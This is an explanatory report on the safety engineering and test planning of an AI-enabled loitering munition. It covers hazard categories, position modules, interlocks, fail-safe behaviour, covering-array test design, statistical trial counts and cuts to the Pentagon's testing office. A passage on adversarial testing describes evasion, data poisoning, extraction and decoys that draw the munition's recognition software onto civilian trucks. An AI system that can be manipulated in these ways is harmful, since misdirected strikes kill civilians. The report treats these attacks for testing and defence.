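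The recognition software's ranking depends on the hazard. For strikes outside the area, it could fall into category 3, with an index of 2, if a separate module had to complete the firing command and the munition had redundant safeguards. A monitor that could only intervene would put the software in category 2, where the index for a catastrophic accident is still 1. Neither arrangement helps with attacks on civilian trucks, because a module that checks position cannot tell a truck from a launcher. Nobody can intervene once the munition loses its data link, so the software is in category 1 for such attacks and needs the full set of analyses.

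Analysing a neural network's code reveals little about how it will behave, because the code consists of repetitive arithmetic. The network's behaviour depends on millions of numbers set during training, and an engineer who reads them learns little about which trucks it will mistake for launchers. DSIAC's *Adapted Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI-Enabled Mission Software Applications*, a summary of a webinar on a US Army safety office's work, acknowledged that the techniques and criteria for assessing software risk "need adaptation". Until better methods exist, a weapons programme has to rely more on testing for the recognition software, and can keep the limits on area and time in separate software small enough for engineers to analyse completely.

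#### Which version is current

The current version is MIL-STD-882E with Change 1, dated 27 September 2023. GlobalSpec's catalogue entry, *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), lists it as active and current, and the Air Force test centre's May 2026 rules still cite it. Pentagon officials reported in October 2024 that a working group had found 62 gaps in the standard. They expected a new edition, MIL-STD-882F, if the responsible council approved one (DeLuca and Vega, 2024, *MIL-STD-882E*). The catalogue does not list that edition.

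Change 1 added civilian harm to the standard. *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status* (Hales, 2023) explains that a Pentagon action plan had called for safety reviews to incorporate features such as a pre-planned abort after launch, a way to render a weapon safe, and an adjustable explosive yield. The changes Hales lists define civilian harm and include its mitigation among the requirements a programme may have to identify, but they do not mention those three features or alter the software tables. A programme that wants an abort function must write it into its own specification.

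### Area and time limits in a separate module

The Department of Defense ranks ways to reduce a risk by effectiveness. Designers should first try to eliminate the hazard, then change the design to reduce it, then add engineered safeguards, then warnings, and rely on procedures and training last. If a town lies 60 kilometres from the launch site and the munition's battery can carry it only 40, the munition cannot strike the town even if all its software fails. Telling operators not to select the town is much weaker protection. The Department of the Air Force puts the probability of human error in safety-critical tasks at between 0.001 and 0.1, and its test centre does not let engineers claim the lowest accident probabilities for a safeguard that relies on human action.

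A battery's limited charge cannot prevent an attack on a village in the middle of the search area, so the munition also needs an engineered safeguard. The simplest is a small module, with its own processor and power supply, that stores the boundary, the exclusion zones and the time limit. It checks the target's position and the time against these limits, then permits or blocks the attack. The module does not process images, and the recognition software cannot change the stored limits.

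The module prevents any error in the recognition or guidance software from causing an armed attack outside the stored limits, provided that its boundary, position and clock are correct. If an operator mistypes a coordinate, the module will enforce the wrong boundary.

False satellite signals are more dangerous than jamming because jamming is easy to detect, while false signals can look normal. The module can compare the satellite position with an inertial estimate, which the munition calculates from its measured accelerations and turns. But an enemy can shift the false signals gradually, so that the difference between the two positions looks like ordinary drift in the inertial estimate. Comparing the ground below with stored images gives another independent check, though it works badly over snow or featureless fields.

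Drift also explains the illustrative test results for jamming, in which the munition met its standard for 5 minutes without satellite navigation but not for 10. If the inertial estimate of its position drifts by 10 metres a minute, the error reaches the 50-metre allowance after 5 minutes. After that, the module should block attacks even if the munition is still some distance from the boundary.

The clock needs similar protection. Many systems get the time from satellites, so false signals could set the clock back and extend the search. The module should measure time from launch with its own oscillator, and the operator should load the age of the last reconnaissance along with the boundary.

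Limits on the number of attacks are easy to enforce when one launcher controls all the munitions, because it can stop releasing them at the limit, but harder to enforce across several launchers. Suppose two launchers share an allowance of ten munitions and lose contact with each other after releasing two each. If each launcher is still allowed to release the remaining six, they could release 16 in total. Giving each launcher a fixed allowance of five before the mission avoids this, but leaves some munitions unused if one launcher finds no targets.

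### Arming interlocks

The module's decision must control something physical to have any effect. An interlock is a device that prevents an action until a condition is met. Fuzes have long used interlocks to protect the people who handle ammunition, for example by blocking the explosive train until the fuze senses both the shock of launch and a sustained flow of air. The example munition can enforce its limits in the same way, with a switch in the firing circuit that closes only while the module sends a permission signal. The switch must open if the signal or the power fails, so that the attack is blocked if the module stops working.

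A switch that keeps the firing circuit open until permission is given prevents the warhead from firing without it, provided no other path leads to the detonator. Engineers have to check for other paths, such as test connectors, shared wiring or a maintenance setting left on. The switch can also get stuck closed, so a cautious design puts two different kinds of switch in series. This makes an unwanted explosion less likely but a dud more likely, because a fault in either switch can block a legitimate attack.

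An interlock that disarms the warhead does not stop the munition from flying, and a heavy munition that dives into a truck at speed can still kill the driver.

### Runtime assurance

In runtime assurance, a monitor checks the complex guidance software while the weapon is operating and switches control of the steering to a simpler backup program before the weapon breaks a stated limit. Engineers can then use guidance software that they cannot fully verify, as long as they can verify the monitor, the switch and the backup.

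The monitor has to intervene while recovery is still possible. Suppose the munition flies at 40 metres a second and its usual banked turn has a radius of about 280 metres. If it heads straight for the edge of its permitted airspace, the backup needs 280 metres to turn it parallel to the edge. A one-second delay adds 40 metres, and the possible position error adds another 50, so the monitor must switch to the backup at least 370 metres before the edge. Keeping the munition 370 metres from the edge at all times would be simpler, but in a square area of 20 square kilometres it would put about 30 percent of the airspace off limits. A monitor that accounted for the munition's heading could let it fly closer when travelling along the edge, but engineers would have a more complicated program to verify.

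Runtime assurance works only for limits that the monitor can calculate. It also fails if a shared sensor gives both programs wrong data, if wind or damage prevents the backup from making the expected turn, or if the monitor intervenes at a bad moment. For example, pulling out of a dive 50 metres above the ground could send the munition into the houses beyond.

A programme could try to extend the method to target recognition by adding a second recognition program, perhaps one using radar instead of a camera, and allowing an attack only if both agree. If each has a false-identification rate of 1 percent and their errors are independent, the combined rate falls to 0.01 percent. But if each detects 90 percent of the launchers, again independently, both detect only 81 percent, which is below the munition's 85 percent standard. The errors are also unlikely to be fully independent, because a truck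 carrying metal pipes may resemble a launcher on both radar and camera. A second program can reduce false identifications, but it cannot guarantee the target's identity as a position check can guarantee the boundary when its inputs are correct.

### Abort commands and self-disarming

An abort command lets an operator stop an attack for reasons that no module can check, such as the arrival of a school bus. It works only if the link is intact, the operator notices the problem and the command arrives before the last few seconds of the dive. The command also needs authentication, or an enemy could stop attacks by sending false aborts.

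Engineers have to decide what the munition does when it loses contact with its operator. With an ordinary abort command, the munition continues unless it receives a signal, so jamming removes the operator's control. Engineers can instead make the munition's permission to attack expire unless the operator's station keeps renewing it, for example every two seconds, so that jamming stops the attack. This protects civilians better, but the enemy could easily defeat the munition by placing a jammer beside each launcher. The commander could require renewed permission near a village and allow the munition to continue without it over empty farmland.

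Self-disarming limits the danger a munition poses after its mission. If the munition finds no target, a timer drains the capacitor that powers the detonator, so the fuze can no longer fire. This works only if the timer and power path still function after a crash or a hit. The explosive also remains on the ground, where a child may find it or an enemy may reuse it. Self-destruction leaves less behind, but it scatters fragments over whatever is below.

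### Choosing the fail-safe behaviour

When one of these mechanisms prevents an attack, the munition is still in the air, so its design must also include fail-safe behaviour. This is what the weapon does when it reaches a limit or loses an input. The US Department of Defense's definition of failure includes lost communications, jamming, false signals and decoys, so a design has to provide for these as well as for broken parts. The department's AI principles also require the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that shows unintended behaviour, and a weapon that is out of contact has to do this automatically.

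| Behaviour | Where it suits | Whom it endangers |
|---|---|---|
| Stop attacking and circle | Short interruptions, when contact may return | Friendly aircraft nearby, and people below if the battery runs out |
| Return to the launch site | Reusable drones with reliable navigation | The launch crew, if the warhead is still armed or the enemy follows the drone back |
| Disarm and come down | Single-use munitions over empty land | People on the ground, and anyone who later finds the explosive |
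| Continue the mission | A ship's gun during a missile attack | Anyone whom the lost input was protecting |

No single behaviour is safe for every weapon. If a ship's gun stopped firing whenever it lost contact with the operator's console, one broken cable could get the crew killed. A munition searching for launchers can usually abandon the attack without directly endangering its own side, although a surviving launcher may later shoot down an aircraft.

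For the example munition, a sensible rule is to continue only if no limit depends on the missing input. Losing the data link does not affect the position check, and the illustrative tests covered flights without the link, so the munition may continue unless the commander has required supervision. Losing satellite signals affects the boundary, so attacks must end after 5 minutes. If the navigation sources disagree, the munition should disarm at once. When it reaches its time limit with reliable navigation, it can disarm and fly to an empty field that the commander chose before launch. Without reliable navigation it cannot find that field, so the least bad choice is to disarm and descend slowly where it is, using its camera to steer away from roads and buildings if possible.

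The Senate committee's draft would require manual fail-safe controls. These help while the link works, but the munition still needs an automatic response for when the link fails.

Engineers must also decide how the weapon responds when two failures occur together. If the munition loses its link and then its satellite signals, the stricter of the two responses should apply, and a brief return of the signals should not rearm it. The US Department of Defense calls the set of permitted changes between operating states a state transition matrix. After initial operational testing, each new or revised operating state, such as a "return to launch site" mode added to a fielded munition, needs its own tests, and a change to the matrix may mean testing the whole weapon again.

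### Limits that software cannot check

A simple program can compare position, time and number with stored values. It can still be wrong if an input is false, but engineers can state how large the input error may be and add a margin. Target type is harder to check because the recognition software only estimates it and will make some mistakes at any threshold. "Attack only listed launchers" can be accepted as a limit if tests show that the error rate is low enough in the conditions of use.

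Other limits depend on facts that the munition's sensors cannot reliably detect, such as who is a civilian, whether a crew is surrendering and whether the expected harm would be excessive. A camera may detect a person beside a launcher, but it cannot tell whether that person is a soldier or a mechanic the crew forced to help. A coded rule such as "do not attack if civilians are present" would protect civilians only as well as the software could recognise them, even though it would make the statement of limits look complete.

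The commander has to meet these requirements by restricting where and when the weapon is used. To protect civilians, the commander can use recent imagery, exclusion zones and short searches. To protect enemy crews who surrender, the commander can keep the munition away from places where ground troops are closing in on them, or require an operator to watch each attack and renew permission. If neither is possible, the commander should not use the munition for that mission.

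These restrictions turn a judgment about people into coordinates and a time limit that the module can enforce, but the judgment can become outdated before the time limit expires. Suppose staff find a field empty at noon and 200 refugees camp there at 12.20. At 12.25 the module will still permit an attack on a launcher beside the camp, because the launcher is inside the boundary and the time limit has not expired. The statement of limits should therefore record the reason for each boundary, name the person who must cancel the mission if that reason no longer holds, and state whether that person can still contact the munition after launch. If not, the commander must allow for everything that could change before the munition disarms.

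## Testing the weapon at and beyond its limits

Testing shows whether a position module meant to protect a village works in flight, and it replaces a guessed false-identification rate with a measured one. In developmental testing, engineers compare the weapon with its specification while they can still change the design. In operational testing, ordinary crews use the weapon in realistic conditions before fielding.

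### The US test manuals

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which took effect on 9 December 2024, sets the rules for operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. The department's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), dated February, covers developmental testing. A companion on autonomous systems, the *DTE of AS Guidebook* (2025), followed in September. Slides from CSIAC (2025), a Pentagon information centre, explain that manuals set out what a programme must do and guidebooks describe how to do it.

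The Department of War's page for its *DT&E of Software Guidebook* still listed the AI guidebook in February 2026, and *DoDI 5000.98 and DoDM Information*, a page from the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), still listed the manual in March. The manual draws part of its authority from Directive 3000.09, so the rewrite that the White House ordered in June could change the manual too. A programme should check for newer editions before it plans its tests.

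The manual concentrates on supervised learning, in which software learns from labelled examples, so it covers the example munition's recognition software. It excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, until test procedures for them mature. If the munition had learned its search pattern by trial and error, or took its orders from a large language model, the army would have to devise and defend its own test procedures for those parts. The Pentagon's developmental testers acknowledge in *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems* that comprehensive testing has become difficult even for simpler software.

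### From the data audit to trials with ordinary crews

A sensible programme starts with the cheapest tests and moves to more expensive tests only after the weapon has passed the cheaper ones. The table shows this sequence for the example munition, with illustrative standards.

| Stage | What it can show | What it cannot show | Result that should stop the programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data audit | Whether the images cover the intended conditions and carry correct labels | How well the software performs | The developer has seen the images reserved for testing |
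| Component tests | Error rates of one part with controlled inputs | How the parts affect each other | More than 1% false identifications, or any permission to attack outside the stored limits |
| Simulation | Behaviour in thousands of situations, including dangerous ones | Effects that the simulator's makers omitted or got wrong | A strike outside the area that engineers cannot explain |
| Hardware in the loop | Timing and behaviour of the real electronics | Effects of real lenses, vibration and weather | Classifications that differ from those in the component tests |
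| Range trials | Performance of the whole munition against real vehicles | Performance amid ordinary traffic or against a real enemy | An attack outside the area, or a failure to disarm |
| Operational tests | Performance with ordinary crews in realistic conditions | Rare failures, and conditions nobody tried | Detection below 85%, or more than 1% false identifications |

If a bad result stops testing, engineers must find the cause, correct it and repeat every earlier test that the correction could affect before the next stage begins. The programme should write down which results would stop testing before it starts, because a team that has already booked a range and paid for 50 munitions will be tempted to treat a bad result as an exception.

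#### Auditing the data

The Department of Defense manual distinguishes four sets of data. Developers use a training set to teach the software and a validation set to adjust its settings. They share a test set with the testers so that both sides measure the same thing. The testers keep an independent set to themselves. It shares no items with the other sets and mixes familiar conditions with new ones.

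Requiring the training set and the independent set to have no item in common is a weak safeguard for video, because two frames taken a second apart are separate items but nearly identical. If one is in the training set and the other in the independent set, the software can score well simply because it was trained on the same truck in the same field. Testers should therefore separate the sets by vehicle, place and day.

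Wrong labels limit what testers can measure. If 20 of 1,000 images labelled "civilian truck" show launchers, perfect software will appear to have a false-identification rate of 2 percent, twice the munition's limit. The independent set also becomes less useful over time, because the developer learns a little about the hidden images from each result the testers report. After several rounds of correction and retesting, the testers need new images. The manual provides for the set to grow over time.

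#### Testing the parts

Component tests check the recognition software, the position module and the arming switches separately. According to the manual, training the same software repeatedly on the same data can produce different models, because training is partly random. A test result therefore applies only to the version tested, and a retrained version has to pass the tests again.

The position module is simple enough for a harsher method called fuzz testing. Testers feed it a long series of random and impossible inputs, such as a latitude of 95 degrees or a clock that runs backwards, and check that it blocks the attack every time.

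CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, cautions that technical measures of a single module may not correlate directly with the weapon's operational performance. For example, software that recognises launchers in sharp test images may do worse when the munition banks and the picture blurs.

#### Testing the electronics and the whole munition

In hardware-in-the-loop tests, the munition's real electronics sit on a bench while a computer feeds them simulated images and navigation signals. These tests matter because the software often changes when it is adapted to the weapon's hardware. A small processor may need a compressed version of the neural network, and the manual requires testers to consider the effects of compression. If compression raises a truck's score from 0.79 to 0.81, the truck passes the munition's threshold of 0.80 and becomes a target.

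The bench also reveals delays. The earlier example of the runtime monitor used a delay of one second, during which the munition flies 40 metres. If the real processor takes 1.5 seconds, the munition flies 60 metres, and the monitor must switch to the backup program 390 metres from the edge of the permitted airspace instead of 370.

Range trials fly the complete munition, usually with an inert warhead, over real vehicles. Ground instruments must track its true position because testers cannot detect its receiver's errors from the receiver's own data. Conditions on a range are also more controlled than in battle. The trucks belong to the army and follow assigned routes, and testers cannot jam signals freely if this would disrupt aircraft or telephones outside the range. CNAS recommends broadening test safety policies to reflect that a failure of an uncrewed system poses a different risk to human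 life than a failure of a crewed one. This could make testing more efficient.

In operational tests, ordinary soldiers plan the mission, load the boundaries and launch the munition. The manual requires testers to evaluate the AI model together with the rest of the system and the people who use it. Separate trials are needed to determine whether an operator can notice a mistake and abort in time. Operational tests are expensive, so component tests should already have revealed faults such as software that confuses trucks with launchers.

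### Covering combinations of conditions

The munition's operating-conditions table had seven factors. Testers cannot choose the season on a given day, so they vary the other six factors within one set of flights and repeat that set in each season. With three levels each, those six factors have 3⁶, or 729, combinations.

Combinatorial testing reduces the number of flights by covering every pair of levels at least once. It assumes that most failures depend on one factor or on two acting together. Six factors with three levels each form 15 pairs of factors, and each pair of factors has nine pairs of levels, so there are 135 pairs of levels to cover. Each flight covers 15 of them, so at least nine flights are necessary. The design below covers all 135 in 13 flights.

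Suppose engineers have retrained the munition's software to work in villages, at dusk and against inflatable decoys, where it fell short before. All the levels are illustrative.

| Flight | Terrain | Light | Camera angle | Trucks per km² | Decoys | Jamming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Farmland | Midday | 45° | 0.5 | None | None |
| 2 | Farmland | Overcast | 30° | 1 | Painted | Satellite signals |
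| 3 | Village | Midday | 30° | 1 | Painted | Data link |
| 4 | Hedgerows | Dusk | 45° | 1 | Painted | Data link |
| 5 | Hedgerows | Overcast | 60° | 0.5 | Painted | Data link |
| 6 | Hedgerows | Overcast | 30° | 2 | None | Data link |
| 7 | Hedgerows | Overcast | 30° | 1 | Inflatable | None |
| 8 | Farmland | Dusk | 60° | 2 | Inflatable | Data link |
| 9 | Hedgerows | Midday | 60° | 2 | Inflatable | Satellite signals |
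| 10 | Village | Overcast | 45° | 2 | Inflatable | Satellite signals |
| 11 | Village | Dusk | 30° | 0.5 | Inflatable | Satellite signals |
| 12 | Village | Dusk | 60° | 1 | None | Satellite signals |
| 13 | Village | Dusk | 60° | 2 | Painted | None |

Mathematicians call such a design a covering array. The US standards institute, NIST, publishes tables of them for planning software tests. NIST explains that the smallest possible size is generally unknown, so a slightly shorter design may exist for six factors.

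Four of the 13 flights (2, 9, 10 and 11) combine decoys with the loss of satellite navigation, which the munition's earlier tests never did. Repeating the 13 flights over each of green crops, bare soil and snow takes 39 flights in total and also tests bare soil at shallow camera angles, another combination missing from the earlier tests.

The design leaves 716 of the 729 combinations untested in each season. Its 13 flights also cover at most 260 of the 540 possible combinations of settings for three factors. None of the flights combines dusk, a 30-degree camera angle and two trucks per square kilometre. If trucks resemble launchers only when they stand close together and the camera views them from a low angle in poor light, all 13 flights could succeed without revealing the fault. Covering all 540 takes at least 27 flights per season. A simulator can run all 729 full combinations, which leaves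 the live flights to check the pairs and any combination that showed a problem in simulation.

Three further weaknesses affect any design of this kind:

- One flight in each set of conditions can expose a gross failure but cannot establish a 1 percent error rate, which takes many more trials.
- A failed flight does not identify its own cause. If flight 11 goes wrong, testers must repeat it with one factor changed at a time, which takes up to six more flights.
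- The design covers only the factors that somebody thought of. If nobody listed wet roads, no flight will deliberately include them.

The Department of Defense manual suggests that testers look for missing factors by measuring how much the test data differ from the training data, and by checking whether combinations of features that occur in the real environment also occur in the test data. Comparing the test data with ordinary reconnaissance video would quickly show that roads are often wet.

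### Testing at each limit

The covering design samples conditions within the range that the programme wants to claim. Testers also need trials just inside each limit, exactly on it and just outside. For limits that the munition's software enforces, the illustrative trials look like this:

| Limit | Just inside | On the limit | Just outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target appears at least 150 m inside the boundary | 160 m | 150 m | 140 m |
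| Dive starts at least 20 seconds before the time limit | 22 s | 20 s | 18 s |
| No more than 5 minutes without satellite signals | 4 min 50 s | 5 min | 5 min 10 s |
| Navigation estimates differ by no more than 50 m | 48 m | 50 m | 52 m |
| Reconnaissance no more than 60 minutes old | 59 min | 60 min | 61 min |

The munition should permit the attack in the first column of trials and block it in the last. The trials at the limit catch a common programming mistake, in which the code uses "less than" where the specification uses "less than or equal to". They also expose specifications that don't define what should happen at exactly 5 minutes.

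Testers can set such exact values on the bench but not in the air, where the munition may misjudge a target's position by up to 50 metres. A target 140 metres inside the boundary may then appear to be 170 metres inside, and the munition will attack it. This attack is not a failure, because the 150-metre margin allows for the error. An attack on a target that is actually only 90 metres inside would be a failure, because it shows that the position error can exceed 50 metres. In flight trials, testers must therefore judge the result by the target's true distance from the boundary.

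No switch enforces a limit of capability, so a weapon can keep operating beyond it. The munition's camera, for example, still works at 65 degrees below the horizontal, although the programme claims performance only up to 60. Testers should measure how quickly performance falls beyond that point. If the detection rate falls from 87 percent at 60 degrees to 84 percent at 65, an error of a few degrees matters little. But if the false-identification rate rises from 1 percent at 60 degrees to 12 percent at 63, the programme should lower the limit to perhaps 55 degrees.

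Some trials should go far beyond the limits, into conditions in which no commander would intend to use the munition. Testers might cover half the camera lens with mud or cut off satellite signals for 20 minutes. The munition passes if it stops attacking and carries out its fail-safe behaviour, even if it finds no launchers. It fails if it attacks the wrong object. Testers should also test limits in combination, for example by cutting off satellite signals when the munition is close to the boundary and nearly out of time.

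### Checking the simulator against live trials

Testers can use a simulator to study failures that would be too dangerous to risk on a test range, but the results are reliable only if the simulator resembles reality. The Department of Defense manual requires verification, validation and accreditation. Verification establishes that the simulator does what its designers specified. Validation establishes that it matches the real world closely enough for a stated purpose, and accreditation is an official's acceptance of it for that purpose.

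To validate a simulator, testers fly a set of trials, run the same situations in the simulator and compare the results. They should record the simulator's predictions before the flights, so that nobody can adjust it to fit the results. Suppose it predicts a detection rate of 90 percent at a camera angle of 45 degrees, and the flights give 88 percent. At 30 degrees it predicts 87 percent, but the flights give 70. The simulator is accurate enough at 45 degrees but overestimates detection at 30. If engineers adjust it to match the 30-degree flights, those flights can no longer test it, and the testers need new ones, perhaps at 35 degrees.

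A simulator's final results can match real ones by accident. It might draw launchers too sharply and make the haze too thick, so that the errors cancel out on an average day. On a clear day, it would overstate the detection rate. Testers can catch this by also comparing intermediate quantities, such as the contrast between vehicle and ground, the software's scores and the error in the munition's position. They must also record which version of the simulator they validated, because the validation may not hold after an update.

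Validation often misses errors that the simulator and the weapon share. Suppose a munition's navigation error must stay within 50 metres, and engineers measure the drift of its inertial navigation on a laboratory bench at 10 metres a minute. They use this figure both to set a 5-minute limit on flight without satellite signals and to program the simulator. In the air, vibration raises the drift to 15 metres a minute, so the error reaches 50 metres after 3 minutes 20 seconds. In the simulator, every flight stays within 50 metres for the full 5 minutes, and running a million more would not reveal the mistake.

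A shared map causes a similar problem. If the munition compares the ground with stored images that are 80 metres out of place, and the simulator builds its landscape from the same images, the simulated munition will always calculate its position correctly. Live trials can also repeat a shared error if the "launcher" on the range is a mock-up that engineers built from the same drawings used to make the training images. To find such errors, the programme needs evidence from a separate source, such as surveyed points on the ground, a captured launcher or a simulator that another team built from its own measurements.

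### Testing against an opponent who adapts

The decoys in the 13 flights never change, but an enemy who loses a launcher will try something else. A test against an adaptive opponent therefore needs a second team that tries to defeat the munition with camouflage, decoys and jamming, sees the results and tries again.

Averages are much less informative in such a test. Suppose the munition detects 90 percent of launchers overall but only 40 percent of those under one kind of netting. Once the enemy discovers this, it will put that netting on most of its launchers, and the overall detection rate will fall toward 40 percent.

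An opponent may also want the munition to hit the wrong object, which is the danger that prompted the June letter from Senator Gallego's office. The opposing team should therefore try both to hide launchers and to draw attacks onto other objects. Hidden launchers waste munitions, but a misdirected attack could kill truck drivers. If the team can reliably misdirect attacks with cheap materials, the programme should stop.

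The Department of Defense manual requires live fire testing, which examines survivability and lethality, to include several kinds of attack on the AI itself. Evasion manipulates the software's inputs so that it gives a wrong answer. Data poisoning corrupts the data that developers use to train or test it. Interrogation probes the software with questions or inputs to learn how it responds. The manual also lists extraction, which in computer security usually means copying a model or its training data, though the manual's glossary defines it more loosely.

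Flight trials are a poor way to find poisoned data, because the software may behave normally until the pattern an attacker planted appears. The data audit gives better protection if it traces where each batch of images came from and who could have altered it.

The result depends heavily on the opposing team's knowledge, time and materials. A team that has only watched the munition fly will find fewer ways to defeat it than one that has its software and a month to experiment. The statement of limits should record these conditions along with the result, since "resisted decoys" means little without them. Engineers will usually respond to a defeat by retraining the software on the decoys that fooled it. The opposing team then needs to attack again with new ideas, or the retest will show only that the software has learned the old decoys.

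### Groups of cooperating weapons

Munitions that share information can fail in ways that a single munition cannot. Suppose one munition mistakes a truck for a launcher and reports it to two others. The others score the truck at 0.70 on their own, below the threshold, but their software counts the first munition's report as evidence and raises the scores to 0.85. The operator now sees three munitions agree, although all three identifications rest on one mistake.

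The number of possible situations grows much faster than the number of munitions in the group. Five munitions have 10 links between them, and if each link can be working or jammed, there are 1,024 possible patterns. Fifty munitions have 1,225 links, which produce far too many patterns to test. The order in which messages arrive also matters, because two munitions that each receive the other's message late may both attack the same launcher.

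The Pentagon's manual requires testers to characterise emergent behaviour, meaning the unexpected patterns that arise when munitions interact. A successful trial with five munitions is weak evidence that 50 will work together. The radio channel might easily carry the traffic of 30 munitions but become congested with 40, so that warnings and target cancellations arrive too late.

Testers can fly five real munitions together with 45 simulated ones that exchange messages with them. This costs much less than flying 50 real munitions, but it does not test 50 real radios operating in the same airspace. The statement of limits should therefore give the size of the largest group flown with only real munitions, and list any larger group that included simulated ones separately. Testers should also remove munitions from the group at random and split the group in two, because gunfire and jamming will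 do the same.

### Who does the testing

In the United States, each armed service has its own agency for operational tests. Military testers "ultimately answer to the service", says Dan Grazier of the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, in Responsible Statecraft's *Why would the Pentagon want to hide weapons testing results?*. Congress created DOT&E in 1983 as an independent check, after scandals that included the M16 rifle's malfunctions in Vietnam. *Test subject Pentagon cuts target ODOT&E* quotes Douglas Schmidt, the former DOT&E director who approved the AI manual, on why such an office is needed: "You don't want the students to grade their own papers." DOT&E reviews the test plans and reports of the programmes on its oversight list, and reports to the defence secretary and Congress. It cannot cancel a weapon, the same article explains.

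#### The cuts of 2025 and 2026

On 27 May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's testing office to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader. Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) put the previous staff at 94, including 82 civilians. Lawmakers and Responsible Statecraft put it at 126. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, counts authorised positions, including vacant ones. The civilian positions in the table in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) add up to 89 in May 2025, 30 in June and 45 in January 2026, so the Pentagon has reversed part of the cut.

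The oversight list also shrank, from 265 programmes in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025, by GAO's count. GAO attributes the reduction to several factors, so the staff cuts may not explain all of it.

A proposed funding cut came later. The account for operational testing received $348.7 million for 2025 and $336.1 million for 2026. For 2027 the Pentagon requested $112.4 million, a cut of two-thirds, according to *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026) from the Department of War (the Pentagon's new name). Congress decides how much the office receives. In its defence act for 2026, it had told the secretary to request enough for the office to do its duties.

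#### The case for the cuts and the objections

Hegseth argued in the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025) that the office performed redundant and non-essential functions that the law did not require and that slowed the delivery of the best weapons to the troops. He expected the reorganization to save more than $300 million a year. Military leaders had long complained that the office was too risk-averse, became involved too late and took too long to produce its reports. Former defence officials said in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'* that the cuts could speed up fielding but risked losing independent oversight.

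Slow testing does harm if it keeps a useful weapon from soldiers, and GAO found that the reorganisation had streamlined some of the office's processes. The evidence that the office caused serious delays is weaker. Responsible Statecraft reported that independent assessments had found no undue delay or expense from its testing. In August, the Office of Senator Warren (2026) published a letter in which members of the armed services committees complained that the Pentagon had still not produced any analysis to justify the cuts.

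GAO found that the cuts had reduced the office's capacity for oversight. The officers who assess individual programmes told GAO that they had received more programmes, sometimes in fields they did not know. They feared that weapons would reach the troops with undocumented faults. A work stoppage on a support contract also disrupted their access to test data for about two months. Much of this evidence comes from the affected staff, and GAO's summary does not identify a weapon that reached the troops with a fault because of the cuts. DOT&E states in its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) that it continued to ensure adequate testing.

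Outsiders now have less material to judge by. In late July 2026 the office took 25 years of annual reports off its public website. According to Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026), a defence official said that adversaries could use AI to combine unclassified details into profiles of US weaknesses. The concern is plausible, since an enemy who read that a munition fails at dusk would know when to move. But the reports were already unclassified, and the lawmakers pointed out that the law requires a version that can be released without restrictions. Responsible Statecraft found that anyone with the exact link could still download many of the reports, so the removal hindered casual readers more than foreign intelligence services.

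How the army buys the example munition could matter more than the size of the office. The "middle tier" route lets the services field prototypes faster by skipping some of the usual steps. In 2024 the office received $10.6 million to extend its oversight of such programmes, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). By February 2026 its oversight list included 15 of roughly 110 such programmes. Some officers there told GAO that the services might use this route to avoid certain tests. If the army bought the munition this way and the office did not add it to the list, the officials who approve fielding under Directive 3000.09 would still have to judge whether the tests were adequate, relying largely on what the army's own testers told them.

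## How many trials are enough

The example munition must misidentify no more than 1 percent of the civilian trucks it observes. In each trial, the munition observes one civilian truck and testers record how the software classifies it. A few dozen flights cannot show that the munition meets this limit, because one with a much higher error rate would often complete them without an error. Testers need enough trials that a munition that exceeds the limit would probably misidentify at least one truck.

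### The bound for trials without failure

If the software misidentifies each truck with probability p, and the trials are independent, it completes n trials without an error with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers take p as the rate they want to rule out and choose n so that this probability is no more than 5 percent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

For a rate p of 1 percent, n is −2.9957 divided by −0.01005, or 298.1, which testers round up to 299. For low rates, n is close to 3 divided by p.

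| False-identification rate to rule out | Trials needed, all without error |
|---|---|
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

Statisticians call this 95 percent confidence. It means that a munition with an error rate of 1 percent or more would pass the 299-trial test at most one time in 20. It does not mean that a munition that passes is 95 percent likely to have a rate below 1 percent, because that also depends on how many bad designs reach the test. A test of 100 trials is too short to check for a 1 percent rate, because a munition with exactly that rate has a 37 percent chance of completing it without an error.

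If testers allow one error, they must use the probability of at most one error in n trials, (1 − p)ⁿ + np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹, where p is the error rate. For an error rate of 1 percent, this probability falls below 5 percent at 473 trials. Allowing two errors requires 628 trials.

A good design is more likely to pass the longer test. A munition with a true error rate of 0.1 percent, a tenth of the allowed rate, would fail the 299-trial test 26 percent of the time but the 473-trial test only 8 percent of the time. Testers have to choose between the two before they start. If they plan a 299-trial test but extend it to 473 if they see one error, a munition with a 1 percent error rate has a 7.6 percent chance of passing instead of 5 percent.

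### From trucks to flights

Suppose the officials want no more than 0.001 expected false identifications per flight, instead of the base case's 0.08. The false identification rate they can accept per truck depends on how many trucks the munition observes, which the earlier exposure formula gives for each search area. All the cases are illustrative.

| Search area | Trucks observed per flight | Highest acceptable rate | Trials needed, all without error |
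|---|---|---|---|
| 20 km², no arrivals | 8 | 0.0125% | 23,965 |
| 5 km², no arrivals | 2 | 0.05% | 5,990 |
| 5 km², 12 arrivals an hour | 6.8 | 0.0147% | 20,370 |

A narrower authority therefore needs less evidence. An army that can run 6,000 trials but not 24,000 could still justify approval for 5 square kilometres of quiet farmland. A busy road through the smaller area removes most of the reduction in trials, because it brings in new trucks throughout the search.

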